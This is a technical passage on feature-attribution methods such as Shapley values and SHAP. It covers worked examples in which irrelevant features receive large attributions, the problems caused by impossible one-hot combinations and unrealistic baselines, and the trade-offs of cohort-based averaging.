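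The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues don't test the binary case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, explained 20 examples per network and found that SHAP (a popular tool for estimating Shapley values) and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost every task. But on the tabular data they tested only non-categorical features. They show results for changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, and found similar results with other limits from 1% to 50%. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, as we would expect for small changes. At a vertex, we can't rely on the original network's gradient in the same way, because it needn't match the effect of fully switching an input.

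Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. They define attributions for functions that are 1 on a rectangle and 0 elsewhere, then add these up to get attributions for any continuous model. For two features, one version of their method gives each feature the model's average output when that feature is fixed at its value in the input being explained and the other varies over [0,1]. This version loses the guarantees at the start of this section. For the function $x_1$ at (1,1), it gives 1 to $x_1$ and 1/2 to $x_2$, even though the function doesn't use $x_2$.

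### Irrelevant features with large attributions

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

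In their Shapley values, $v(S)$ is the average output over all vertices that match the explained input on $S$, with every vertex equally likely. In our terms, the baseline is the centre of the cube rather than a single vertex.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four binary inputs, for which the only minimal sufficient set at (0,0,0,0) is $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$. The same is true of a classifier that outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. It outputs 0 at (0,0,0,0), and holding $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees that output. No smaller set does, so $x_1$ is irrelevant.

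To find the Shapley value of $x_1$, we look at how much the average output changes when we fix $x_1$ at 0. The output is always 0 when $x_1 = 1$, so fixing $x_1$ at 0 doubles the average.

| Other inputs still random | Average output, $x_1$ random | Average output, $x_1 = 0$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{11}{64} \approx 0.17$. The attributions must add up to $0 - \tfrac{3}{16}$, so by symmetry the other three features get about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature, $x_1$, therefore has the largest attribution in absolute value. It still does if the baseline is moved to the vertex (1,1,1,1), where $x_1$ gets 1/4 and the others get $-\tfrac{1}{12}$ each. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with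 such a misranking exist for every number of inputs from four upwards.

This example is less damaging than it looks if we keep the signs of the attributions. Setting $x_1$ to 0 makes an output of 1 more likely, and the other three inputs bring the output down to 0. From the signs, a reader can correctly identify $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ as the inputs that pushed the output below its average, but ranking by absolute size discards the signs.

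A second example doesn't depend on how we treat the signs. Suppose a model with two inputs outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $a$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $b$ if $x_2 = 1$. At (1,1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. With the centre of the cube as the baseline, the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{4 - a - 3b}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b-a}{8}.$$

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses $a = -\tfrac12$ and $b = \tfrac32$, which gives the relevant feature an attribution of 0 and the irrelevant one 1/4. With the single baseline (0,0), the attributions are 1/2 and 1, so the ranking is still wrong by this standard. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains the general technique of choosing outputs in regions that don't matter for the prediction to produce the desired averages.

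*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that relevance and attribution measure different things by arguing that a measure of importance shouldn't give 0 to a feature that is crucial to the prediction. It adds that earlier authors justified Shapley values on the grounds that they link influence to non-zero attributions.

The examples show that an input with an attribution of 0 can still influence the output. In the second example, switching on $x_1$ raises the output by 1.5 if $x_2$ is off and lowers it by 0.5 if $x_2$ is on, and these effects cancel after weighting. This doesn't violate the Dummy axiom, which requires only that an input with no effect gets 0. The "irrelevant" $x_2$ does have an effect when $x_1 = 0$, and whether that effect should count depends on the question. It partly explains why the output differs from the baseline output, but it isn't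 needed to guarantee the prediction.

The critics' later paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), narrows their objection from the Shapley value itself to the choice of $v$, and proposes new choices that respect relevance. For instance, we could set $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the four-input example, $x_1$ then gets 0 and each of the others gets 1/3. Averaging how often the prediction stays the same isn't enough, because for a Boolean classifier this either leaves the output as it is or swaps 0 and 1, so the absolute sizes of the attributions don't change.

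With this choice of $v$, the attributions no longer divide the difference in output among the inputs, so they don't measure how much each input contributed to it. Checking whether $S$ is sufficient can require running the model at every vertex that matches the explained input on $S$, although logical reasoning tools can avoid this for some models. A single such vertex with a different prediction makes $S$ insufficient, even if no real input resembles it.

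### Combinations that never occur in the data

The multilinear extension stops the attributions from depending on fractional inputs, but they still depend on vertices that no real input could match. This is clearest for categories. A common way to encode the direction a house faces is to use one binary input per direction, exactly one of which is 1, known as a one-hot code. Suppose the baseline house faces north, the explained house faces east, and nothing else differs. Two inputs change, so the square has four corners, one of which faces both ways and one of which faces neither. The attributions add up to the correct total, but

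$$\phi_{\text{east}} - \phi_{\text{north}} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{neither}).$$

The split between the two inputs therefore depends entirely on how the network responds to two impossible houses, which the training data never constrained.

The share of impossible vertices grows quickly as more categories change. If six categories change between two houses, 12 inputs differ, and only 64 of the 4,096 vertices have valid codes. Impossible vertices also affect the attributions of other features. In a third of the orders, any other input that changes will switch after one of "east" and "north" has switched but before the other has, so we measure its effect on an impossible house.

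For one-hot codes, we can solve this problem by using a single switch for each category. All 64 remaining vertices then have valid codes, and we need far fewer model runs. We lose little, since there was no meaningful way to divide credit between "east" and "not north". We have to merge the inputs before calculating the attributions. Adding the separate attributions afterwards generally gives a different answer, because the Shapley value lacks 2-efficiency.

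Merging codes doesn't make every combination realistic. A house might have every code valid and still combine the area of a studio flat with five bedrooms. For text, no rule separates valid masks from invalid ones. Most vertices are reviews with about half their words masked, which are unlike anything a person would write. Masking whole sentences leaves more natural text, but then we can't see which word in a sentence mattered.

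Changing the replacement values can help, but every choice has its own artefacts. Hama and colleagues note that an image classifier might mistake an oval patch of real pixels on a grey background for a balloon, whereas a blurred background may still contain enough information for it to recognise the object. They tested two replacements on a photograph of an albatross, using a deletion score that is roughly the classifier's average confidence as the pixels disappear. The score was 0.27 when black replaced the pixels and 0.98 when a blurred copy did, so the blurred copy hardly reduced the classifier's confidence.

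A more cautious option is to choose a baseline close to the explained input. Hama and colleagues did this by pairing each house with one of its near neighbours, because mixtures of two similar houses are more likely to resemble real ones. But the attributions then explain only the difference from a similar house, and the mixtures may still be unrealistic. Each pair had at least 4,096 vertices, so even if all 1,591 complete records were among them, more than 60% of the vertices would match no recorded house.

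We can avoid artificial inputs by averaging only over real records that match the explained input on $S$, much as cohort Shapley does. The main drawback is that a feature the model never uses can receive a non-zero attribution. Suppose the model is $x_1$, and the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), equally often. The average output is 1/2, and fixing either input at 1 raises it to 1. At (1,1), each input therefore gets an attribution of 1/4, although the model does not use $x_2$. When Sundararajan and Najmi tried the method on a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten features, it also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

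Matching records also run out as more features are fixed. If each binary feature roughly halves the remaining records, fixing 11 is enough to leave only the explained house out of 1,591, and every feature fixed after that gets 0 in that ordering. With continuous features, fixing one can be enough. Sundararajan and Najmi note that if every value in the explained record is unique in the data, all features get equal attributions, even if their effects on the model's output are very different. Counting nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but they found no clear way to decide how close the values must be.

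Whether an unused feature should get credit depends on why we want the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a fairness review that requires a model to ignore a certain feature. If the model does ignore it, a non-zero attribution to that feature would wrongly suggest that the model broke the rule. But Hama and colleagues point out that a model can ignore race and still have a discriminatory effect, because other features are associated with race. Attributions from the extension with a fixed baseline can show that the model never used race, but they can't reveal that association.
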